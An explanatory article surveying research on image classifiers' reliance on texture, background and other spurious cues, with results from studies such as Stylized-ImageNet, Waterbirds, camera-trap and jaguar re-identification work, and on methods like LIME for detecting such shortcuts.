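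| Training | ImageNet accuracy | Top-5 accuracy | Detection score | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 92.9% | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.2% | 82.6% | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.6% | 92.1% | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both, then ImageNet again | 76.7% | 93.3% | 75.1 | 73.8 |

The improvements come from training on a mix of ordinary and repainted photographs. The network trained only on repainted pictures, which scored 81%, did no better than the ordinary network at detection and slightly worse on ImageNet-C, though the corruption error isn't adjusted for its lower accuracy on undamaged photographs. On a separate set of distortions, including noise, reduced contrast and scrambled detail, it beat the ordinary network on almost everything except blur.

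The small gain in ImageNet accuracy, from 76.1% to 76.7%, may come from extra training, since the network in the last row had considerably more of it than the ordinary one. The gain in detection is large enough to be more convincing, but it doesn't show that a preference for shape caused it.

### Shape preference and robustness

Geirhos and colleagues argued that relying on shape explains the better results on damaged pictures. Rain or noise easily disrupts surface pattern but leaves the object's shape fairly stable. But repainting also exposes a network to far more varied pictures, which could make it robust whichever cue it relies on.

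Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated the two explanations. They worked with 20 ImageNet categories and an 18-layer ResNet. Besides repainted photographs, they used edge maps, which reduce a picture to black and white contours. Edge maps remove the texture without adding variety of style. The researchers trained networks on different versions of the pictures and then on those versions together with ordinary photographs, so that all of them reached about 87% on undamaged pictures:

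| Pictures used besides ordinary photographs | Shape answers, out of 100 | Texture answers, out of 100 | Accuracy on damaged pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then repainted photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Repainted edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

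Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles makes networks robust and that the preference for shape is mostly a by-product. Networks trained on edge maps gave four times as many shape answers as networks trained the ordinary way, but were slightly less accurate on damaged pictures. Networks trained on blended pictures gave relatively few shape answers and were the most accurate on damaged pictures.

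The experiment used only 100 conflict images that allow both kinds of answer, but the researchers report that the findings extend to 200 categories and to other networks. It shows that the score alone can't be used to predict robustness, but it doesn't show that every way of using shape is useless against damage. A network trained on edge maps may rely on thin contours, which noise can easily break up.

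Later work supports this with other methods. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compared 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in their training. Their shape-bias scores did not consistently predict accuracy on damaged pictures. Among networks without adversarial training, those with higher scores were somewhat better at recognising sketches, cartoons and similar pictures, as expected, since such pictures lack the usual textures. Adversarially trained networks did best on these pictures at a score of about 50%, where neither shape nor texture dominates.

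Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) intervened more directly in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, training a ResNet-50 on photographs with heavy random noise. When they tested it on similarly noisy pictures, its shape score was 78%, up from 21% for ordinary training, but its accuracy across 17 sets of distorted or unusual pictures fell from 56% to 43%. The noise at test time must explain some of that loss. Without that noise, the network's shape score and accuracy were both 57%, so a much stronger preference for shape had raised its accuracy by one percentage point.

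### Shape information that training leaves unused

Mummadi and colleagues also tested whether a network has to learn new features to become more robust. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale each feature map and then multiply it by one learned number and add another. The researchers took a network trained on ordinary photographs and adjusted only these numbers, leaving the filters unchanged, using pictures with the same kind of damage as in the test.

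Accuracy rose from 43% to 77% on blurred pictures and from 61% to 83% on pictures with speckle noise. Adjusting the numbers on repainted photographs instead led the network to give the shape label for 130 of 400 conflict images, up from 63. The original network must therefore already have computed features useful for shape and for damaged pictures but given them little weight. This adjustment isn't a practical defence, because it requires knowing the kind of damage in advance.

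Hermann, Chen and Kornblith found something similar by training small classifiers on the features of AlexNet. Classifiers using the last convolutional layer could identify the shape in a conflict image 77.9% of the time and the texture 65.6% of the time. Accuracy for shape then declined through the fully connected layers. Much of the preference for texture in a network like CaffeNet may therefore arise late, when the network combines its features into a label.

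### Newer and larger networks

Better training doesn't necessarily raise a network's shape-bias score. Gavrikov and Keuper found that ResNet-50s with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have lower scores. Two networks trained with modern recipes scored 13% and 17%, compared with 21% for the original recipe. Modern training does change what convolutional networks rely on, though. Burgert and colleagues found that it substantially reduces their reliance on local shape.

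Comparisons between network designs show the opposite trend. Among 16 networks that Hermann, Chen and Kornblith trained with the same settings, the more accurate ones had higher shape scores. Kim and colleagues found both trends with the original conflict images. More accurate networks had a stronger preference for texture when only the training varied, and for shape when only the design varied. With Kim and colleagues' own images, which show one cue at a time, more accurate networks had a larger shape share in both comparisons. The conflict between the trends may therefore come from the older test, although Kim and colleagues also used different categories and a different measure.

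Their test also helps to compare augmentations. Mixing two photographs, masking parts of one, distorting texture and training on conflicting cues all raised the shape share. Mixing photographs also improved recognition of both cues. If that holds more generally, the trade-off with accuracy in the earlier augmentation experiments isn't inevitable, and a network can learn more about shape without getting worse at recognising coat patterns.

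Vision transformers usually score higher than ResNets. Jaini and colleagues list one at 42% that was trained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger version of ImageNet. Attention alone probably doesn't explain this, given the result for the ResNet-50 with local attention, but a full transformer can also combine distant patches from its first layer. Kim and colleagues found that Swin and CMT, two transformers which build up from local to wider areas, recognised isolated shapes better than the standard design. Recognising overall shape seems to depend on both good local features and access to the whole picture.

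The largest change came with scale. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) describes ViT-22B, which has more than 350 times as many adjustable numbers as AlexNet and was trained on about four billion images. After further training on ImageNet, one version scored 87% for preferring shape over texture, then the highest on record. ViT-22B also correctly classified 83.7% of the damaged pictures in ImageNet-C, compared with 70.1% for a smaller transformer. Further training on ImageNet evidently doesn't always produce a preference for texture. But ViT-22B differs from a ResNet-50 in size, data and design, so we can't tell from this result which of these mattered.

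Generative classifiers scored higher still. Jaini and colleagues built them from programs that produce pictures from text. For two of the three, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, the method works as follows:

1. Add random noise to the picture.
2. Have the program remove the noise, guided by the text "A bad photo of a cat".
3. Repeat this for every other category.
4. Choose the category whose reconstruction is closest to the original picture, averaged over several amounts of noise.

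The third program, Parti, has no noise step and directly calculates how probable the picture is given each text. Imagen scored 99% for shape, Stable Diffusion 93% and Parti 92%, while individual people ranged from 92% to 99%.

Jaini and colleagues suspect that the noise hides fine texture but leaves the broad layout visible, and their experiment with the noisy ResNet-50 supports this. Noise can't be the whole explanation, because Parti scored 92% without it. Imagen received pictures of only 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine texture before classification begins, but Stable Diffusion received 512 by 512 and still scored 93%. The programs also differ in their training data and how they process text, so the cause remains uncertain. The method is very slow for practical classification because it needs at least one reconstruction for every category.

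A higher shape score didn't mean greater robustness in these networks either. Imagen had a higher shape score than ViT-22B but classified fewer of the distorted and unusual pictures correctly, 71% compared with 80%.

### More photographs, or different ones

Khurshudov predicted that larger collections would not solve the problem, because people put patterns on all sorts of things and there will always be another anomaly. In the invented example, ten times as many photographs of the same kind would include ten spotted sofas and 50 cats with hidden coats. The pattern rule would make 60 errors in 10,000, still 0.6%, so the pattern would be as predictive as before.

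Gavrikov and Keuper report a real case of this. A ResNet-50 also trained on 100 million extra unlabelled pictures scored 21%, the same as the original, though it was generally more accurate. Khurshudov's narrow claim that quantity alone is not enough seems to have been right, at least for that network. A larger network might benefit more, since 60 exceptions are harder to memorise than six and a general rule about bodies would cover many of them at once. ViT-22B's results are consistent with this but don't prove it.

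Changing the training data can help. If 100 of the 500 sofas had a big-cat print, a rule based on pattern alone would make 105 errors, and the network would have to learn something else about sofas or cats. Nobody needs to photograph every combination of object and pattern, because Stylized-ImageNet automatically gives each object an arbitrary surface. When trained on these images, the same ResNet-50 design classifies by shape in most cases where shape and texture conflict. Ordinary blur, noise and colour changes achieve part of this effect with less work.

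The evidence better supports Khurshudov's point about further anomalies. Training on repainted photographs improved results on noisy images but worsened them on blurred ones. The three generative classifiers almost always classified by shape rather than texture, but they were considerably worse than people at recognising rotated pictures. They might well label the upright sofa correctly and still fail on the version that Khurshudov turned on its side.

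## Background and other context cues

One of Khurshudov's first guesses was that a network tells the spotted cats apart by their surroundings. Surroundings are context cues, which lie outside the object. These cues include the background, such as the savanna behind a cheetah, and things that usually appear beside the object, such as the fingers holding up a tench. The sofa's print is not a context cue, because it is on the sofa itself.

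### Spots on the cat and spots under it

"Texture" describes what a region looks like and "context" describes where it is, so the same region can provide both cues. Grass, for example, has a texture, and it is also a context cue when it appears behind a cow.

A tabby cat on a leopard-print rug is a harder case. The print is a context cue for the label "cat", but for the label "rug" it is the object's texture and the cat is the context. A BagNet doesn't use the positions of its patches, so it would treat spots under a cat much like spots on one. To avoid labeling this cat a leopard, a network needs some way to identify which surfaces belong to the animal.

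Background can help a classifier as well as mislead it. When a tabby lies on a leopard-print rug, the print supports "leopard", but a fringed edge or a strip of floorboard supports "tabby", because leopards rarely lie on rugs.

A spurious cue correlates with the label in the training data but does not make the object what it is, so the correlation can break. A shortcut is a decision rule, such as telling wolves from huskies by the snow behind them, that works on the training and test data but fails when a spurious cue no longer accompanies the label. Grass is a spurious cue for cows by this definition, but someone who sees a distant brown shape in a pasture is still right to think of a cow.

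### When the surroundings are good evidence

People use context too. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues cite the vision researcher Antonio Torralba on this point and add that the background may be necessary when the object is blurred or distorted.

*Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) gives one example of context helping CLIP and one of context misleading it, with CLIP choosing from labels the researchers had picked. CLIP labeled a tight crop of a car a "plug", but labeled the car correctly when given the whole picture. It labeled a crop of an apple correctly with 99% confidence, but labeled the whole picture a tennis ball. The paper also shows a cheetah after a snowfall in South Africa, where the background suggests a snow leopard.

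The clearer the object in an image, the less its background should affect the classification. Suppose an animal on a beach is ten times as likely to be a seal as a cow. If a blurry shape fits a cow three times as well as a seal, the odds are still 10 to 3 in favour of a seal, a probability of about 77%. If a sharp photograph shows horns and legs that fit a cow 10,000 times as well as a seal, the odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of a cow, even on a beach.

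A network can misuse the background in two ways. It might treat the beach as 100,000-to-1 evidence for a seal and get even the sharp photograph wrong. Or it might apply the correct 10-to-1 ratio to another coast, where it no longer holds because farmers let their cattle wander down to the sea.

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery, Van Horn and Perona tried real pictures of cows on Clarifai, one of the services Khurshudov had used. For a cow in an alpine pasture, the top five labels included "cow", at 99%. For a cow on a beach, they were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". A third picture, with waves and a boat, got "mammal" but not "cow". Labels such as "beach" are correct, and "cow" might have come sixth, so the pictures illustrate the effect of context without measuring it.

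Researchers give different reasons for calling a cue like grass spurious. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found four main ones, with some papers giving more than one:

| Why a correlation counts as spurious | Papers |
|---|---|
| It does not hold for new data | 126 |
| It is not relevant to the task | 104 |
| Using it is harmful | 80 |
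| A person would not use it | 53 |

Only 12 papers used the definition from statistics, that a spurious correlation is one that is not causal. The reasons for calling a correlation spurious can conflict. Grass is not part of a cow, so it is arguably irrelevant to recognizing one, but people do use it as a cue, and the correlation holds for most new photographs of cows. Bell and Wang also note that no correlation holds for every possible set of data. Researchers therefore have to specify which new data matter, but they rarely do so in their papers.

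### Cropping the background away

If backgrounds mostly misled networks, removing them should help. Janouskova and her co-authors used a detector to find likely objects, cropped the picture to one of them and compared the accuracy with that for the whole picture. They tested ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and SigLIP 2, which like CLIP learned from pictures with text:

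| Test pictures | ConvNeXt, whole | ConvNeXt, cropped | SigLIP 2, whole | SigLIP 2, cropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 82.4% | 82.2% | 82.1% | 77.2% |
| Hard ImageNet, where background and label are closely linked | 81.3% | 76.4% | 74.4% | 57.3% |
| Animals on common backgrounds | 87.3% | 89.2% | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| Animals on rare backgrounds | 71.6% | 77.6% | 82.4% | 83.0% |

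Cropping helps ConvNeXt most where the background is unusual, but it hurts both networks on Hard ImageNet, partly because the detector sometimes picks the wrong object.

The animal pictures also show that the drop in accuracy on rare backgrounds isn't entirely due to the background. ConvNeXt's accuracy is 15.6 points lower on rare backgrounds than on common ones, and cropping the pictures only narrows this gap to 11.5 points. The rectangular crops keep a little of the scenery, but animals in odd places may also be harder to recognise for other reasons, such as pose or lighting.

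A program can use the background for some images and ignore it for others. Janouskova and colleagues classified each image with and without its background and kept the more confident answer, after weighting it by the detector's confidence that it had found an object. For ConvNeXt, this gave 83.4% accuracy on the ImageNet validation set and 77.7% on rare backgrounds, at least as good as the better of the two versions in each case. They acknowledge that some of the gain comes from combining several predictions.

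### Familiar and unfamiliar camera sites

Beery, Van Horn and Perona used camera traps to measure how well classifiers perform in new surroundings. Biologists leave these fixed cameras in the wild, where heat or motion triggers them. The background at each site hardly changes, and no photographer chooses the view.

They took 57,868 pictures from 20 sites in the American Southwest, with 15 classes of animal such as coyote, bobcat and bird. Ten sites supplied the training pictures. For these sites, the researchers trained on pictures from even-numbered days and tested on pictures from odd-numbered days. They also tested on nine sites that the classifier had never had pictures from. The last site helped them decide when to stop training. The classifier was Inception-v3, a convolutional network already trained on ImageNet. The table gives its error on pictures that contain an animal:

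| Input | Familiar sites | New sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |

The error on whole pictures more than doubled at new sites. The mix of species was similar, so that probably doesn't explain it.

With most of the background cropped out, in the second row, the error at new sites was still more than twice the error at familiar sites, so memorised scenery may not be the whole explanation. New sites also differ in camera, lighting, distance and angle. Familiar sites are easier partly because the training and test images come from alternating days, so the same coyote may appear in both. Cropping did halve the gap, from 22 percentage points to 11, so the background may well contribute. But cropping also enlarges the animal, which helps with small or distant ones at every site.

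Training on more pictures from the same sites improved accuracy at new sites only a little. Accuracy was 80.6% with a quarter of the cropped training pictures, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them.

Performance dropped far less at new sites for programs that only had to find the animal, without naming it. In *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) therefore proposed running a general animal detector first, then training a classifier for the new region on a smaller set of labelled pictures. *WildIng* (2026) combines the 2018 pictures with pictures from the Serengeti to test how well models transfer between continents.

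### Objects on exchanged backgrounds

Xiao, Engstrom and their co-authors isolated the background more directly, by cutting objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasting them onto other backgrounds. They grouped some of the categories into nine broad classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Each class had 450 test pictures. They made several versions of each picture, including these:

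- The object on a background from another picture of the same class.
- The object on a background from a random class.
- The background alone, with a strip of it repeated to cover the whole picture, including the place where the object had been.

The second version removes the link between background and label. The first is the control, because it has the same rough edges from cutting and pasting but keeps that link. These are the results for two ResNet-50s, one trained on all of ImageNet and one only on pictures from the nine classes:

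| Test pictures | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Background from the same class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background alone | 17.8% | 43.6% |

The network trained on the nine classes classified 44% of images correctly without the object, compared with 11% for random guessing, so backgrounds carry plenty of information about the label. Networks trained only on backgrounds did about as well, at 40 to 50%.

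Replacing a matching background with a random one lowers this network's accuracy by 14.3 points, but the ImageNet network's by only 6.0. Xiao and colleagues found that training on finer categories narrowed the gap by only 2.3 points. They tested this because telling 116 breeds of dog apart might force a network to attend to the dog, since many breeds share the same lawns. Larger training sets hardly changed the gap, so the difference remains unexplained.

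The best-known figure from this work is that 87.5% of the objects are vulnerable to an adversarially chosen background, meaning that at least one background makes the network answer with the background's class. This isn't the error rate for ordinary or random backgrounds. If the search covers the test pictures from the other eight classes, it has 3,600 backgrounds to try for each object. Even if each background independently had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of fooling the network, 97% of such searches would find at least one that did.

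Some backgrounds are much more misleading. The worst insect background made a ResNet-50 classify 52% of non-insect objects as insects.

The researchers also report that a network needed the background for about 35% of the pictures, meaning that it classified the original correctly but not the same object on a random background. This figure probably overstates the need because it includes errors caused by cutting and pasting, which lowered accuracy from 96.3% to 89.9% even when the backgrounds matched.

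Training on objects with random backgrounds reduced classifiers' dependence on the background, much as training on random painting styles reduces their preference for texture. Accuracy on random backgrounds rose by 17.3 points, while accuracy on images showing only the background fell to 15%. Accuracy also fell somewhat on the original photographs, where the background is useful.

The more accurate of the networks trained on ImageNet generally lost less accuracy when the background was random, but backgrounds can still mislead newer methods. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (2025) tested CLIP on frames from videos that show a person performing one action against the background of a different one. Choosing from 400 actions, CLIP named the person's action for 4% of the frames and the action that matched the background for 15%. When the background came from a weather forecast, it answered "presenting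 weather forecast" 89% of the time. Some reliance on the setting is reasonable because a single frame shows little of a movement, but a weather map is poor evidence when the person is visibly doing something else.

A strong preference for shape doesn't prevent this kind of error either. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) reports that generative classifiers like those built from Imagen and Stable Diffusion lost 15 to 19 points in tests of background dependence, far more than a version of CLIP. The generative classifiers' answers depend on the total reconstruction error, and in many pictures most of the pixels belong to the background.

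### Giving rare combinations more weight

The standard remedy for a known spurious cue is to give the exceptions more weight in training. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) created Waterbirds, a widely used test of this remedy, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto scenes of land or water, and the network has to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training set, most waterbirds are on water and most landbirds are on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 pictures show a waterbird on land.

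The two kinds of bird and two kinds of scene make four groups. Average accuracy can hide a failure on the rare ones, so researchers also report the accuracy for the worst group. Sagawa and her co-authors compared three ways of training a ResNet-50:

| Training | Average accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| Equal sampling of the groups | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% |

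Equal sampling, or group-balanced training, draws from each group equally often. Waterbirds on land then make up a quarter of the examples instead of 1.2%, so each of the 56 pictures comes up about 21 times as often. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) instead minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest average loss. If that group is waterbirds on land, with an average loss of 1.6, group DRO would work to reduce that figure directly. Ordinary training could easily leave it high, because it adds only about 0.02 to the average loss over the whole training set.

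Extra weight is not enough if the network can memorise the exceptions. With standard settings, both ordinary training and group DRO classified every training picture correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. Once the loss on a picture is close to zero, giving it more weight barely changes the network. On the worst group of test pictures, the two methods reached only 60.0% and 76.9% accuracy, respectively. Group DRO did much better when the researchers stopped training early or penalised large numbers in the network, so that it could no longer fit every training picture. Without group DRO, these measures made ordinary training worse, because the rare group was the first that the network failed to fit.

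The main requirement is to identify the spurious cue in advance and record it for every training picture. This is easy for researchers who pasted in the backgrounds themselves, but nobody had labelled ImageNet's sofas by their upholstery. The training set also needs some exceptions, because if every waterbird is on water, there are no waterbirds on land to give more weight to.

Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, studied the extreme case in which every training bird matches its background. With a simple classifier on top of CLIP's features, accuracy on the worst-performing group was 61.6% when 95% of the training birds matched their background and 24.5% when all of them did.

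Their own method does not need original photos of birds against mismatched backgrounds. It pastes each bird onto many random backgrounds and averages the resulting features, which keeps the bird's contribution while the backgrounds' contributions average out. It then trains the network to give every picture of that bird features close to this average. Worst-group accuracy was 91.8% even when every bird in the original training photos matched its background. Ordinary training on the same pasted pictures reached 71.4%, so the variety of backgrounds explains much of the gain but not all of it.

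The pasted pictures came from the same collections of birds and scenes as Waterbirds, so the test was fairly easy. On real photographs of two pairs of similar birds, the method still improved worst-group accuracy by more than 10 points over the unmodified networks. Zaazou and Thomas note that it works only if the spurious cue can be spatially separated from the object. It could therefore help with the cat on the rug, but not with the sofa, because the print cannot be separated from the sofa.

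### Which jaguar is it?

Rueda-Toicen, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?*, studied a task in which the coat pattern, the misleading cue on Khurshudov's sofa, is the right one to use. Biologists count jaguars and follow their movements by recognising individuals in photographs, and each jaguar has its own arrangement of rosettes. A network that takes a shortcut and matches photographs by background, such as a riverbank, could fail to recognise a jaguar that has moved, and could mistake two jaguars that visited the same spot for one.

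The researchers collected photographs of 31 jaguars from the Brazilian Pantanal, using 1,895 for training and 371 for testing. A segmentation program marked the jaguar's pixels. The researchers then made two versions of each test photograph, one with only the jaguar and one with only the background. In the background version, an image generator filled the gap left by the jaguar with vegetation.

The fill is important because blacking out the jaguar leaves a hole that still shows its outline and pose. For the network MiewID-MSv2, pictures with such a hole scored 85% as high as pictures of the jaguar alone, compared with 52% when the hole was filled. A generator can add clues of its own. Xiao and his co-authors had avoided using one because it might learn to fill a gap in a flower with an insect. The jaguar researchers reduced this risk by asking for plants and no animals, and by repeating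 the test with three sets of fills.

A network is scored by taking each test photograph in turn and ranking the other 370 by how similar their features are to its own. Average precision measures how close to the top the ranking puts photographs of the same jaguar. If there are two such photographs and they come first and fourth, the precision is 1/1 at the first and 2/4 at the second, so the average is 0.75. The final score averages this over each jaguar's photographs and then over the jaguars, so that the most photographed animals don't dominate. A random ranking would score about 0.04.

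Dividing the background-only score by the jaguar-only score gives the background ratio. These are five of the 16 models in the study's comparison, none of which had any training on these jaguars:

| Model | Whole photograph | Jaguar only | Background only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiewID-MSv2 | 0.297 | 0.292 | 0.151 | 0.52 |
| DINOv3 | 0.298 | 0.296 | 0.228 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.218 | 0.227 | 0.205 | 0.90 |
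| EfficientNetV2-M | 0.200 | 0.199 | 0.206 | 1.03 |
| I-JEPA | 0.238 | 0.238 | 0.278 | 1.17 |

Three of the 16 had a ratio above 1, meaning they matched jaguars better from pictures without the jaguar. A fourth had a ratio of almost exactly 1. Photographs of one jaguar probably often come from the same encounter, with the same plants and light. The researchers removed near-duplicates, but they looked for them in the jaguar-only pictures, so shots with a new pose and the same background could remain.

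MiewID-MSv2 and DINOv3, a vision transformer trained without labels, have almost the same score on whole photographs, so someone choosing between them by it would miss that DINOv3 gets much more out of the background. MiewID-MSv2 and EfficientNetV2-M share a design, but the first was trained on wildlife photographs and the second on ImageNet, so the difference in their ratios, 0.52 against 1.03, comes from training.

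The ratio compares what a model can get from each part alone, not what it uses when both are present. I-JEPA scores 0.278 on backgrounds but only 0.238 on whole photographs, so adding the jaguar evidently interferes with the background match. A ratio of 0.52 therefore doesn't mean that a third or a half of the model's evidence comes from the background.

A falling ratio can also be misleading, because the model may still match backgrounds almost as well as before. After further training on cut-out jaguars, MiewID-MSv2's ratio dropped from 0.52 to 0.31, mainly because the model had become much better at recognising jaguars. Its jaguar-only score rose from 0.292 to 0.472, while its background-only score barely changed, from 0.151 to 0.148. The two scores are therefore more useful than their ratio. Testing whether the model uses the background less in a whole photograph would require exchanging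 backgrounds, as Xiao and his co-authors did.

Even the jaguar-only score doesn't measure the effect of the coat alone, because a cut-out keeps the animal's outline and pose. In a wider set of 102 trained models, silhouettes scored at most 86% as high as cut-outs, and less than 35% as high for half of the models. The coat therefore adds a good deal, but outlines are of some use. The study also covers only one species in one region.

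### The same cue in different tasks

A network can identify the species from the general look of the coat alone, but identifying an individual animal requires information about how the rosettes are arranged, which a Gram matrix tends to lose.

This changes which training methods are safe. The random left-right flips in CaffeNet's training are harmless for the label "jaguar". But a jaguar's flanks have different patterns, so a flipped photograph shows a coat the animal doesn't have. Rueda-Toicen and colleagues trained a model on cut-outs with and without flips. Flips lowered its score for matching photographs of the same flank from 0.716 to 0.632 and hardly changed its score for matching across flanks, which went from 0.477 to 0.490.

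Whether a cue is spurious likewise depends on the question and on where the classifier will be used, and not on whether the cue is a texture, a shape or a background:

| Question | Coat or print | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a jaguar or a cheetah? | Good evidence | Helpful in the wild, misleading in a zoo |
| Which jaguar is this? | The right evidence | A shortcut |
| Is this a sofa or an animal? | Misleading on a sofa in a big-cat print | A living room is helpful |
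| Where did the photographer stand? | Little help | The right evidence |

Outside the Waterbirds test, which treats the background as irrelevant by design, a lake is reasonable evidence that an unclear bird is a duck. Surroundings also help identify fungi, since many species grow only in certain habitats and often in groups. When Janouskova and her co-authors cropped photographs to the fungus, the accuracy of BioCLIP, a model trained on pictures of living things, fell from 18.6% to 13.6%. A ConvNeXt they trained on the cropped photographs reached 45.0%, compared with 47.6% for one trained on whole photographs. The detector cropped fungi more crudely than other objects, which may explain part of the loss.

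## Finding texture and context errors in ordinary photographs

Researchers who swapped backgrounds or repainted surfaces already suspected a particular cue. Someone with only a trained classifier and a set of photographs first has to find out which cues to suspect, and the classifier's test accuracy helps little with that.

### Why test accuracy misses these errors

Test photographs usually come from the same searches as the training photographs, so the same cues go with the same labels in both. The spots-only rule from the invented collection of cats and sofas would therefore score about as well on new photographs from that collection as on the training photographs, but it would still label every visibly spotted sofa as a cat.

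Some errors can't show up in the test set. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, found a bird feeder in 15% of ImageNet's training photographs of hummingbirds, and part of a feeder in another 15%. These feeders appear only in the hummingbird category, and none of the 1,000 categories is for feeders. The test set doesn't include feeders without hummingbirds, so a network that labelled every feeder "hummingbird" would lose no accuracy.

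A cue that two categories share can cause test errors that are easy to overlook. Jets of water appear in photographs of both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, so networks label many fountains "fireboat". ImageNet has only 50 validation photographs per category, so even if a network got every fountain wrong, its overall accuracy would fall by just 0.1 percentage points.

Test accuracy can also favour the worse of two classifiers. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained two text classifiers to sort newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. They trained the first on the original posts and the second after removing many clues that would not carry over to other texts, such as authors' names. The first classifier scored higher on test posts from the same newsgroups (94.0% against 88.6%) but lower on websites about the same two subjects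 (57.3% against 69.0%).

### Explanation maps and the husky on the snow

An explanation map highlights the parts of a picture that contributed most to a label. The method that Ribeiro and his co-authors proposed, LIME, makes one as follows:

1. Divide the picture into small regions of similar colour.
2. Make many copies of the picture, each with a different random selection of regions hidden.
3. Record the probability that the classifier gives to the label for each copy.
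4. Fit a simple formula that adds up a weight for each visible region, and highlight the regions with the largest weights.

Suppose a picture has only two regions, a dog and the snow around it. A classifier gives "wolf" a probability of 90% when both are visible, 20% when only the dog is visible, 85% when only the snow is visible and 15% when both are hidden. Hiding the snow lowers the probability by 70 points whether or not the dog is visible, and hiding the dog lowers it by 5, so the map would highlight the snow.

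The best-known example of such a map is of a husky that a classifier mistook for a wolf. Ribeiro and his co-authors deliberately built the classifier to make this mistake, though people sometimes retell the example as the discovery that a network had learned to detect snow. The researchers chose 20 training photographs so that every wolf was on snow and no husky was, then trained a simple classifier on features from an early layer of Google's Inception network. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light area at the bottom.

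The experiment was about whether people would notice. The researchers showed ten of the classifier's answers to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. Eight answers were right. The two errors were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students then saw the same pictures with explanation maps and answered the same questions again:

| | Before the maps | After the maps |
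|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier to work well in the real world | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The maps probably helped, but the study had no comparison group, so some of the effect might have come from looking at the same ten pictures a second time. The case was also easy, because the classifier depended on one large, nameable cue and the ten pictures included an exception in each direction. The result does not show how often people would find a subtler cue in a network that uses several.

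A more basic limitation for questions about texture is that a map shows where the classifier found its evidence, but not which property of that region mattered. If a map highlights a jaguar's flank, the classifier may have used the rosettes, the orange colour or the curve of the back. Likewise, in the husky example, a light area without any snow might have had the same effect. In another of the paper's examples, Inception labelled an acoustic guitar "electric guitar" and the map highlighted the fretboard. This makes the mistake easier to understand, but doesn't show whether Inception used the fretboard's outline or its pattern of frets.

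A heat map sometimes covers more than one object. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) show a network feature whose heat map covers both a cougar and some wires. To find out which the feature responds to, they adjusted the picture's pixels to increase the feature's value. This strengthened the wires but not the cougar.

Each map also explains only one answer, so somebody has to decide which pictures to examine. If they examine only mistakes, they will miss the photographs that the classifier labelled correctly because of the background.

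### Sorting features into core and spurious

Singla and Feizi started from a network's features instead of individual pictures. They call a feature "core" if it responds to something that is always part of the object, and "spurious" if it responds to something that tends to appear with the object. They used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 because the features of such networks are usually easier to interpret.

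The last layer before the logits has 2,048 features. For each category, the researchers multiplied each feature's average value by the weight connecting it to the category's logit. A feature with an average of 2 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1 to the logit on average. They kept the five features with the largest contributions.

Workers on Mechanical Turk then looked at the five photographs that activated each feature most, along with heat maps and versions that exaggerated the feature. Five workers judged each feature, and the majority decided whether it showed the main object, a separate object or the background. Of the 1,160 features across 232 categories, they classed 160 as spurious. In 93 categories at least one feature was spurious, and in "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt" all five were. The 232 categories included those on which networks did best and worst, so these proportions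 may not hold for ImageNet as a whole.

To measure the effect on other networks, the researchers added random noise to photographs, mainly where a feature's heat map showed that it was active. For each feature, they used the 65 training photographs per category that activated it most. An ordinary ResNet-50 correctly labelled 95.4% of the photographs of drakes (male ducks) before noise was added. Noise on any of the spurious features, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on the core features, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points. The network evidently relied heavily on the surroundings to label drakes correctly.

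The drake was an extreme case. In 34 of the 93 categories, noise on some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core region. This count is generous because it compares the most damaging spurious region with the least damaging core region. Across all the categories, noise on spurious and core regions lowered accuracy by similar amounts in each of four networks. That is still worrying, because noise on the object should ideally lower accuracy more.

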